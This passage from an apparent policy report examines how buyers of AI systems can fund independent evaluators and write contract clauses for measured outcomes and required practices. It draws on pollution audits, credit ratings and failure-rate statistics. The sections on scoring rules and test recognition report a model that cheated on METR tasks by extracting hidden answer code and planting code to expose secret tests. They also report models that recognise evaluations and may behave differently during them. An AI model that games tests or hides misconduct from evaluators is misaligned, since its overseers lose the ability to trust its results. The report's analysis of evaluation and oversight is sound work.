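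The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, and better information changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

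### Why no single change gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. They had too few plants to test each measure separately, and they expected some of the measures to fail alone. If auditors are paid more but not checked, they can keep the money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still invent the readings. Even with back-checks, auditors who depend on plants for work still gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

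The researchers could estimate a separate effect only for the accuracy bonus, because it started a year after the other parts. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The timing suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but every auditor in the group became eligible at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

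A developer that pays its usual laboratory through a central fund has adopted only one part of the reforms tested in Gujarat, and the experiment did not measure that part's effect separately. Rules on rotation and certification also have limits. Gujarat's old system had both, but a plant that had to replace its auditor could choose another lenient one.

### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a company or government will fail to repay its bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) originally charged the investors who used its ratings. In 1974 it began charging the issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so researchers could compare the two agencies.

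*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while it charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. A general change in S&P's methods would more likely have raised its other ratings too.

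However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a contract with the issuer should help an agency obtain non-public information. It finds that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After the agencies adopted issuer payment, their ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies. This suggests that S&P's ratings had been too low when it had less information.

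Both effects may have contributed, since an agency can learn more from a client and also treat it more leniently. The higher ratings were concentrated among weaker bonds, but this doesn't show which effect was responsible, because private information may be most useful for rating those bonds. A comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggests leniency. It looked at companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one, and found that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

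The argument about information is relevant to AI because, according to Brundage and colleagues, even the best outside assessments do not yet draw extensively on non-public information, whereas independent auditors in more established industries do. A developer may share more with an overseer it chose. But a buyer can require access in the contract regardless of who pays, so it can get an informed overseer without accepting one that depends on the developer.

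### Who funds AI evaluators in late 2026

METR relies on donors. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Commitments may cover several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they indicate how quickly donors' interest grew. METR still employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. It said that it took no payment from OpenAI for its part in the review of the Hugging Face attack. Investors have also put money into the field. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August.

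METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still have ties to the people around it, so a buyer should ask about donors' investments and evaluators' shareholdings as well as fees.

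METR has made at least one unwelcome finding about Anthropic's work. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review.

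Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed whether a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, could speed up AI research. The agreement was unpaid, and it let Anthropic review and edit the summary while METR approved the final text. METR therefore kept its access after one public criticism. This is weak evidence about smaller evaluators, whose withdrawal a developer could explain away more easily.

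A firm's own employees may also worry about speaking to an overseer. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed their account.

Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Accenture can also work for other developers, and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

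Accenture is too large to depend on the fee. It reported revenue of about $70 billion for its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal payments over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. The same amount would be nearly 15 times the contributions METR received in 2024.

But Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic content. In December 2025 the companies formed a joint business group to help other businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging report about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a comparable problem at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It audited Enron's accounts while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees.

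The evaluators' open letter, published the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, sets conditions for this kind of relationship. Its signatories, more than 200 by October, say that AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and they want developers to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as internal safety staff.

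The letter's conditions, as The Straits Times quotes them, allow a developer to pay its evaluator a fixed fee, so Anthropic's direct payment to Accenture meets them if it does not depend on the results. Tom's Guide pointed out that the joint business group is harder to reconcile with the condition on other commercial business.

### The case for a pooled fund

Anthropic says that evaluation funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also favours a pool that governments would pay into. She told Jefferson Public Radio that without one, AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

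*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05 per cent, into a fund. At that rate, a company that spent $19 billion would contribute $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them. Assessors would switch to assessing a different company after a set period, and they could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

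Their model is the German inspection association TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Those owners had a strong interest in honest inspection because an explosion would wreck their premises. An AI developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may bear much less of the damage, so self-interest is a weaker basis for a voluntary AI fund.

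A contribution formula makes it harder for a developer to punish criticism by cutting its payment, but a voluntary member can still leave the fund. Legislators could prevent this by making contributions compulsory.

The Gujarat experiment does not show whether such a fund would stay independent. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test a pool financed by the firms being overseen. They also chose the auditors by lottery, whereas officials running a permanent fund would have more discretion and more time to form relationships with those firms.

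### Two replies to pooling

Developers can reply that they know best which evaluators they need. Gujarat's auditors were largely interchangeable because they measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures, but AI evaluators have different expertise. A team good at finding security holes may know nothing about pathogens, and guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology list fields as different as privacy, mental health and physical safety. A lottery among all evaluators would therefore often assign one with the wrong expertise.

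Learning a developer's systems also takes time. Suppose an evaluator works 60 days a year and spends the first 15 days of the assignment learning the systems. If the fund replaces the evaluator every year, a quarter of the paid time goes on learning. If it replaces the evaluator every three years, the share falls to about 8 per cent. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better for complex work such as financial auditing.

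These are good reasons to let the developer describe the skills required, but the developer doesn't need to pick the evaluator. The fund could draw at random from those who qualify and keep each one for several years. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but random choice would achieve little if only two evaluators qualified, especially if both hoped to work for the developer later.

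The other reply is that companies can capture the assigner, gaining enough influence to direct its choices. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, and that the non-profit running the fund take advice from both industry and civil society. Each of these arrangements gives companies a chance to gain that influence. A captured fund could also do more damage than one developer's compliant laboratory, because it would send lenient overseers to every member. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

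Some critics of developer-paid verification favour a fund, but AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital when judging a developer's safety.

A fund could copy one protection against capture from the Gujarat audit study. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks held a different class of certification and could not audit the study's plants, so they had no business to win from those plants. Duflo and colleagues still warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than two years. A fund could make this harder by rotating the back-checkers and publishing how it made each assignment.

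A buyer can separate selection from payment without waiting for an industry fund. A hospital, for example, could ask an association of hospitals to choose among qualified laboratories, and several hospitals could share the cost. If the developer must pay, the contract can require it to deposit a fixed fee before the work starts and forbid it to replace the laboratory because of the laboratory's findings. In 2008, New York's attorney general obtained a similar safeguard through an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings.

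## Specifying measured outcomes

After deciding who selects and pays the overseer, the buyer needs to specify in the contract how the parties will judge the result. The hospital in the earlier examples wants fewer than 1 summary in 10,000 to omit a recorded drug allergy. Even with this numerical target, the hospital and the developer could both count honestly and still disagree about whether the system had met it.

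### The parts of an outcome clause

A clause that both sides can apply has to settle six points.

| Part | What the hospital's clause could say | What can happen if the clause leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A summary fails if it does not name a drug allergy listed in the patient's record | The developer argues that "reacts badly to some antibiotics" was close enough |
| Population | Every summary that staff request, on all wards | The developer tests only short, tidy records |
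| Sampling | The hospital draws summaries at random after the developer has fixed the version | Someone picks easy cases |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence | A small test without failures counts as success |
| Period | Each new version, and every quarter | January's result covers a different system in June |
| Scoring | Two pharmacists score each summary separately, and a third settles disagreements | The party with more to gain decides the doubtful cases |

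When a contract limits failures, the unit counted matters as much as the number. Suppose an AI agent takes 200 steps to complete a task and has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step. It will fail at least once in about 2 per cent of tasks, which may be far too many for a buyer who thought the limit applied to whole tasks. Some steps may also matter more than others. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of agents that work through a sequence of steps, concludes that a clean record limits the risk of the whole sequence only if someone has also specified how much harm each failure would do.

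A system can also satisfy a single measure in a way that defeats its purpose. A system that copied the patient's entire record into every summary would never omit an allergy, but it would be useless to a busy doctor. The hospital therefore needs a second limit, perhaps on the length of the summary.

### China's paired thresholds

China's standard for generative AI services pairs its limits in this way. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. A commercial catalogue page, *GB/T 45654-2025*, still listed it as valid in March 2026.

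Under the refusal limits already mentioned, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and may refuse at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. To check this, the tester draws at least 300 questions of each kind. The second limit is needed because a model that refused everything would meet the first.

Both percentages come from an appendix of reference methods. The main text gives no percentage for refusals or answers. It requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer the rest. It also requires at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion of the state to disclosing trade secrets. The appendix's test for this uses at least 1,000 questions.

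The standard sets the minimum size of each question bank and the subjects it must cover, and requires the bank to change at least monthly, but it doesn't specify the questions. Two companies could therefore both report a 95 per cent refusal rate after using questions of very different difficulty.

Chance also affects which models pass. If the limit is 5 failures in 100, a model tested on 300 questions must refuse at least 285. If the questions are a random sample, a model that would refuse 93 per cent of all such questions has about a 10 per cent chance of passing, and one that would refuse 96 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of failing. A larger sample would reduce both errors. A few thousand questions would reliably separate these two models, but testing against a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 would take far more.

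### How many clean cases a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases and each case is an independent trial. The chance of it getting one case right is 1 − p, so the chance of it getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The tester has seen n cases and no failures, and wants to know how high p could plausibly be. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

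(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the solution is about p = 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Any system with a higher rate would show at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such tests.

To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 3/n to be at most 1/10,000, so n has to be about 30,000. If a pharmacist takes three minutes to check each summary, the hospital has to pay for 1,500 hours of work, or 3,000 hours if two pharmacists score every case.

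Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where it puts an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. The bound is not an estimate of the risk, because a harmless drug tested on 300 people gets the same upper bound, 1 per cent, as a drug that injures 1 person in 500 but happened to injure nobody in a trial of the same size.

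*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to the hospital's scorers. If the pharmacists notice only 80 per cent of omitted allergies, finding none in 30,000 summaries supports a rate of no more than 1 in 8,000. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, they would have to find none in about 37,500 summaries.

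The tests that AI developers commonly use are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated that a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 has a 73.1 per cent chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and a 59.4 per cent chance on AdvBench, which has 520. A clean result on the largest set the paper reviewed, which had 2,100 requests, supports only the claim that the model gives harmful answers to no more than about 1 request in 700.

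Buyers can sometimes reduce the number of cases needed by excluding those that cannot fail. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does this for software by proving that part of a program is correct and sampling only from the rest. The hospital needs no such proof, because a summary cannot omit an allergy from a record that lists none. If 20 per cent of its patients have a recorded drug allergy, a limit of 1 in 10,000 summaries equals a limit of 1 in 2,000 among those patients' summaries. About 6,000 clean cases from that group are then enough, a fifth of the number needed when sampling from all patients.

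All these figures concern a failure that the clause names, but the system may also fail in ways that nobody thought to list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance that the next case will show a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. A much older estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good illustrates the idea by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 3,000 summaries contain six kinds of error that each appeared once, the chance that the next summary contains a new kind is about 6 in 3,000, or 1 in 500. The hospital could also set a limit on this figure. Both methods work only for the population the testers sampled, so they can't predict failures on a ward whose records the testers didn't include.

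### Paying on a small sample

A hospital that can't afford to check 30,000 summaries might instead check 5,000 and pay the developer a bonus if none fails. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000, and so just misses the target, would earn the bonus 61 per cent of the time. One that fails four times as often would still earn it 13.5 per cent of the time.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 5,000 cases | Chance of no failures in 30,000 cases |
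|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,500 | 13.5% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 78% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 74% |

The larger test protects the hospital but is harsh on good developers, because a system with half the permitted failure rate passes only 22 per cent of the time. The test also makes disputes more bitter, since a single doubtful summary can decide the whole payment.

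The parties can soften this by allowing a few failures in a larger sample. To keep the same 95 per cent protection, the hospital needs about 47,000 cases if it allows one failure, 63,000 if it allows two and 77,500 if it allows three. With three failures allowed, the system that fails 1 time in 20,000 passes about 46 per cent of the time. The hospital must decide whether fairness to the developer is worth two and a half times as much checking. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software that learned by trial and error, also finds that the required sample grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

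The contract must also fix the sample size and the number of permitted failures before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a developer can repeat the test until the system passes by chance. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of no failures in 3,000 cases, but over 14 such tests it has a better than even chance of at least one with no failures. The simplest defence is to count every run. Alternatively, the parties can use an "anytime-valid" bound, which lets the tester check the data repeatedly and stop early but usually requires somewhat more cases.

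### Dependent cases and changing systems

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the hospital's 30,000 summaries come from only 300 patients, with 100 summaries each. If the system's mistakes depend entirely on how a patient's record is laid out, the hospital has tested only 300 layouts, and finding no mistakes supports an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the error rate.

Most samples fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure how closely results from the same group resemble each other with a correlation, usually written ρ. A sample of n cases in groups of m is equivalent to roughly n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. If ρ is 0.1 in the hospital's sample, the 30,000 summaries are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 900. The hospital would do better to check one summary from each of 6,000 patients who have allergies.

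This problem is often hard to see in published AI results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in developers' own documents. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, each of which the model could attempt 30 times. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. A buyer who put any of these counts into the 3/n formula would get a meaningless bound. A reported rate of 0 per cent also needs a denominator and a rounding rule, since 4 failures in 1,000 trials rounds to 0 per cent.

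Deliberate attacks violate the assumption in a different way. An attacker who finds one request that defeats a model's safeguards can repeat it a thousand times and share it with others. A random sample of ordinary requests might not contain it.

If the system changes during the contract, even sound sampling may not show that every version meets the limit. Suppose the developer releases a new version every month, and the hospital checks 2,500 summaries from each. A year without failures covers 30,000 cases, but the upper bound on any one version's failure rate is only about 1 in 830. The annual average can also hide a bad month. If one version fails 1 time in 1,000 and the other eleven never fail, the average over the year is 1 in 12,000. The developer meets the limit, although for a month its system omitted allergies at ten times the permitted rate. The clause should therefore apply to each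 version separately, and the developer should have to tell the hospital when it changes the model or the software around it. The hospital's own changes matter too, because a new form for recording allergies changes the population of cases even if the system stays the same.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even with well-chosen cases, an evaluator can get several answers from the same data. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model is as likely to succeed as to fail.

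In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its interim submissions that would expose the secret tests. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts to cheat.

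| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A contract might require a developer to strengthen its security once a model's time horizon passes 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered this requirement under two of the three scoring rules. Agreeing on METR's standard rule in advance would have prevented an argument about cheating, but the interval from 5 to 40 hours would still have included the 24-hour threshold.

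METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far better than its rivals at software and research. A contract should specify what happens when a test gives no usable answer. A buyer worried about safety would want the stricter treatment to apply until a better test is ready, while the developer would want a deadline for that test.

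### Defective tests

The test used to measure an outcome is sometimes wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to measure how well AI models write software. Each problem comes from a real software project, and automatic tests check whether the model has fixed it. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of the problems, or about 82. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to be faulty, but those 82 alone make up 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems. The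 most common defect was a test that required a particular implementation. One such test rejected any program that did not use a function name the problem never mentioned.

Such tests make models look less capable than they are, but OpenAI also found an error that makes them look more capable. Every advanced model it examined could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from memory, so these must have been in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A buyer can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

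OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the newer benchmark's 731 public problems were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the problems are broken, a model that passes 80 per cent of the set must have passed broken problems that make up at least 10 per cent of it, and a buyer can't tell from the score whether the model solved them properly.

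Defects in the tests would do more harm if a developer's bonus depended on the score, because the developer would have an incentive to report tests that wrongly fail its model but not those that wrongly pass it. The buyer should therefore have the overseer check a sample of passes as well as failures, and let someone with no stake in the payment remove defective cases. Keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers.

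### Systems that recognise a test

Even a sound test measures only how a system behaves during the test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 92 per cent, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

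The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that some models can tell a test from real use and adjust their behaviour. A model can also recognise a test without changing what it does. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by WFAE, thinks evaluators are losing the ability to observe how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

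Suppose a system fails 1 time in 1,000 in real use, but recognises 80 per cent of test cases as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 5,000. Over 3,000 test cases, it has a 55 per cent chance of showing no failures, compared with 5 per cent if it behaved as it does in real use. A larger sample would measure the failure rate in testing more precisely, but would not bring that rate closer to the rate in real use.

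A falling failure rate can therefore be a bad sign. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in a report published by WFAE, that there is fairly strong evidence that present systems do not game their tasks to serve long-term goals.

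The hospital can guard well against test recognition by running the system on real records for a few months before any doctor relies on the summaries, and choosing afterwards which ones the pharmacists will check. The system then receives no information that distinguishes a checked summary from any other. This works because the hospital can catch an omitted allergy before it hurts anyone. But a laboratory that wants to know whether a model would help to make a weapon has to stage the situation, and the model may detect that it is staged.

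### Harm that appears after approval

New Zealand's leaking houses show how an outcome rule can fail when the outcome takes years to appear. The country's Building Act 1991 introduced a performance-based building code that required walls to keep out moisture and most structural parts to last at least 50 years, and builders could choose how to achieve this.

Councils and private certifiers then approved many houses with a smooth, seamless cladding, often fixed directly to frames of untreated timber. Water that got behind the cladding could not drain away, and the frames rotted. The damage often became visible only years after approval. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion. Owners generally had ten years from the building work to bring a claim, so some discovered the damage too late to sue.

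Poor workmanship, weak inspection and a change in the timber standard contributed to the failures along with the code. But inspectors could not observe whether a new house's frame would last 50 years. They had to predict it from the materials and methods, and a rule that left those open gave them less to check against. After the failures, New Zealand passed a new Building Act in 2004 and tightened its guidance on treated timber and drainage gaps behind cladding.

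Approving an AI system can involve the same kind of prediction. A test before release can show that a system names allergies correctly today, but not that doctors will still read the original records after two years of good summaries. A buyer concerned about such effects needs an outcome clause that requires measurement to continue after approval, and a right to compensation that lasts as long as the harm may take to appear.

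### Why a buyer might still prefer outcomes

Specifying a measured outcome leaves the developer free to find the best method. The hospital's developer could reduce omitted allergies by retraining its model, by adding ordinary software that copies the allergy list into every summary, or by paying a nurse to check. The hospital doesn't need to know which method is cheapest. If the contract had required retraining, the developer might have spent more to prevent fewer omissions.

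This freedom is most valuable when the technology changes quickly. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, makes the same case for outcomes as Hadfield and Clark, and proposes that a government could withdraw a private verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that advocates this model. The argument still applies to an ordinary contract. A limit on omitted allergies would make sense even if the developer replaced its language model with a different kind of system, while a list of attacks written for the old model might not.

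The measured outcome has to be what the buyer cares about. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, but companies still want software that works. A contract that promised a score on that benchmark would have become as outdated as any list of required steps. A better contract would define working software and let the overseer replace the test used to measure it.

Measured outcomes, like a government's checks on private regulators, work best when harm is frequent and visible. They also need evidence that a neutral person can score. Omitted allergies meet these conditions reasonably well, but a catastrophe does not. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion clean runs, or 95 years at one run per second.

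## Specifying required practices

When an outcome is too rare, too slow or too hard to measure, the buyer can instead specify what someone must do to prevent it. A hospital can count omitted allergies, for example, but nobody can run an AI system three billion times to show that it won't contribute to a catastrophe.

No one can tell from a few years without a disaster whether testing before release helped, just as a government couldn't tell from them which private regulator was better. But after every release, anyone with the records could check whether the developer had tested the system beforehand.

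Records can prove that a developer took a step, such as testing, but the buyer still needs some other reason to believe that the step reduces the risk.

### A vague clause and a checkable one

The hospital wants a test of each version of the record-summarising system before staff use it. A hurried drafter might write:

> The developer will carry out appropriate safety testing before each major release and address any significant issues.

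An engineer who tried a few summaries one afternoon would arguably satisfy this clause. The developer decides what is "appropriate", which releases are "major" and which issues are "significant", and it doesn't have to keep a record. A checkable version is longer:

> Before the hospital uses a new version, the laboratory named in this contract tests it for at least 20 business days. The laboratory runs every attack in Schedule A and spends at least five of those days on attacks of its own choice. It keeps dated logs of every run for three years. It sends the hospital a signed report listing each fault it found and each attack it did not complete. The developer responds in writing to every fault before release. The laboratory repeats the test after any change to the model or the software around it, after any incident that harms a patient, and in any case after six months.

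This version settles six things:

- **The step:** a test against a list of attacks, followed by a free search.
- **Who performs it:** a named laboratory. If the clause said only that someone must test the system, the developer's own staff could do it.
- **How often:** before each new version, and at least every six months.
- **The standard:** 20 days and the whole of Schedule A. The five free days matter because a developer that knows the list can prepare for it.
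- **The record:** logs made during the test, which are harder to invent afterwards than a summary.
- **What triggers a repeat:** a change to the system or an injury to a patient.

### Rules that leave the plan to the firm

The sample clause tells the laboratory and the developer what to do. A buyer or government can also require a firm to work out its own precautions. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, calls this management-based regulation. Each firm must review how it operates and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, while the rule specifies neither the result nor the method.

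| Kind of rule | What it fixes | Example for the hospital's system |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | The result | Fewer than 1 summary in 10,000 omits a recorded drug allergy |
| Prescribed step | The action | A laboratory tests each version for 20 business days |
| Management-based | The duty to make a plan and follow it | The developer studies how the system could lose an allergy, writes down its safeguards and keeps to them |

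A management-based rule uses the developer's knowledge. The developer's engineers may know of a weakness that the hospital would never have thought to include in a list of attacks. But the developer also writes the standard that others will use to judge it.

Frontier safety frameworks, some of which the law now requires, largely specify practices. In a framework, the developer of a highly capable model explains which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would make it add safeguards, and how it will decide whether to release the model. An overseer can check whether the developer followed the framework and whether the framework was adequate.

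Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice as well as with its own policies. Suppose Developer A promises 20 days of outside testing before each release and arranges 15, while Developer B promises testing "where appropriate" and arranges two days. An auditor who checked only whether developers followed their own policies would fail A and pass B, even though A's model received more than seven times as much testing, and so would encourage developers to promise less.

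A buyer can limit this problem by setting minimum contents for the plan. The contract could list the risks that the plan must cover and require the developer to state in advance which test results would delay a release. It should also refer to a dated version of the plan, so that the developer can't escape a commitment by rewriting it. If a later version is weaker, the buyer should be able to end the contract. But each of these terms takes away some of the freedom that the management-based rule was chosen to give the developer. A buyer that knows little about the technology may also set the wrong minimum.

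### Whether required plans reduce harm

The best evidence on management-based rules comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Fourteen US states adopted such rules for manufacturing plants in the 1990s, and Bennear used the differences between states to estimate their effect. Bennear compared changes in pollution over time at just over 31,000 plants, so a plant that had always been clean did not count as a success for the rules.

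Plants subject to the rules cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process to use less of a chemical. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also examined state pollution prevention programmes, using differences in their design and when states adopted them, and found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

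Unlike the experiment in Gujarat, neither study was randomised. States chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may have become stricter about pollution in other ways at the same time.

The figures also came from the plants' own reports to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of solvent a year but knows of and reports only 40. A planning rule makes it measure properly, and it cuts its releases to 60. Reported releases rise from 40 to 60 tonnes, even though actual releases fell by 40 per cent. If regulators can't check the figures, another plant could keep releasing 100 tonnes but report 70, making a useless plan look effective.

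Even if the rules worked as well as Bennear's results suggest, a frontier AI developer differs from a chemical plant in two ways. First, a plant's managers can find out whether their plan is working by weighing the chemicals they buy and estimating what escapes, but a developer can't measure the risk that its model will help someone make a weapon. Second, a plant may save money by using less of a chemical, while the safeguard a developer most needs may be to delay a profitable release. The evidence is therefore encouraging but weak for frontier frameworks, because it mainly supports requiring plans for problems that a firm can measure and has some reason of its own to fix.

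### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants, passed outside inspections of its quality system for years while selling a fraudulent product. EU law required PIP to have its implants assessed by a "notified body", a certifier that a member state has put forward as competent. PIP could choose which one, and chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

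According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the certifier had to inspect PIP's quality system, examine the file on the implants' design, and then make sure that PIP kept following the quality system. Around 2000, PIP's managers began to fill some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel that safety standards required. They kept these purchases out of the company's books and falsified invoices to make it appear that PIP had bought the expected amount of medical gel.

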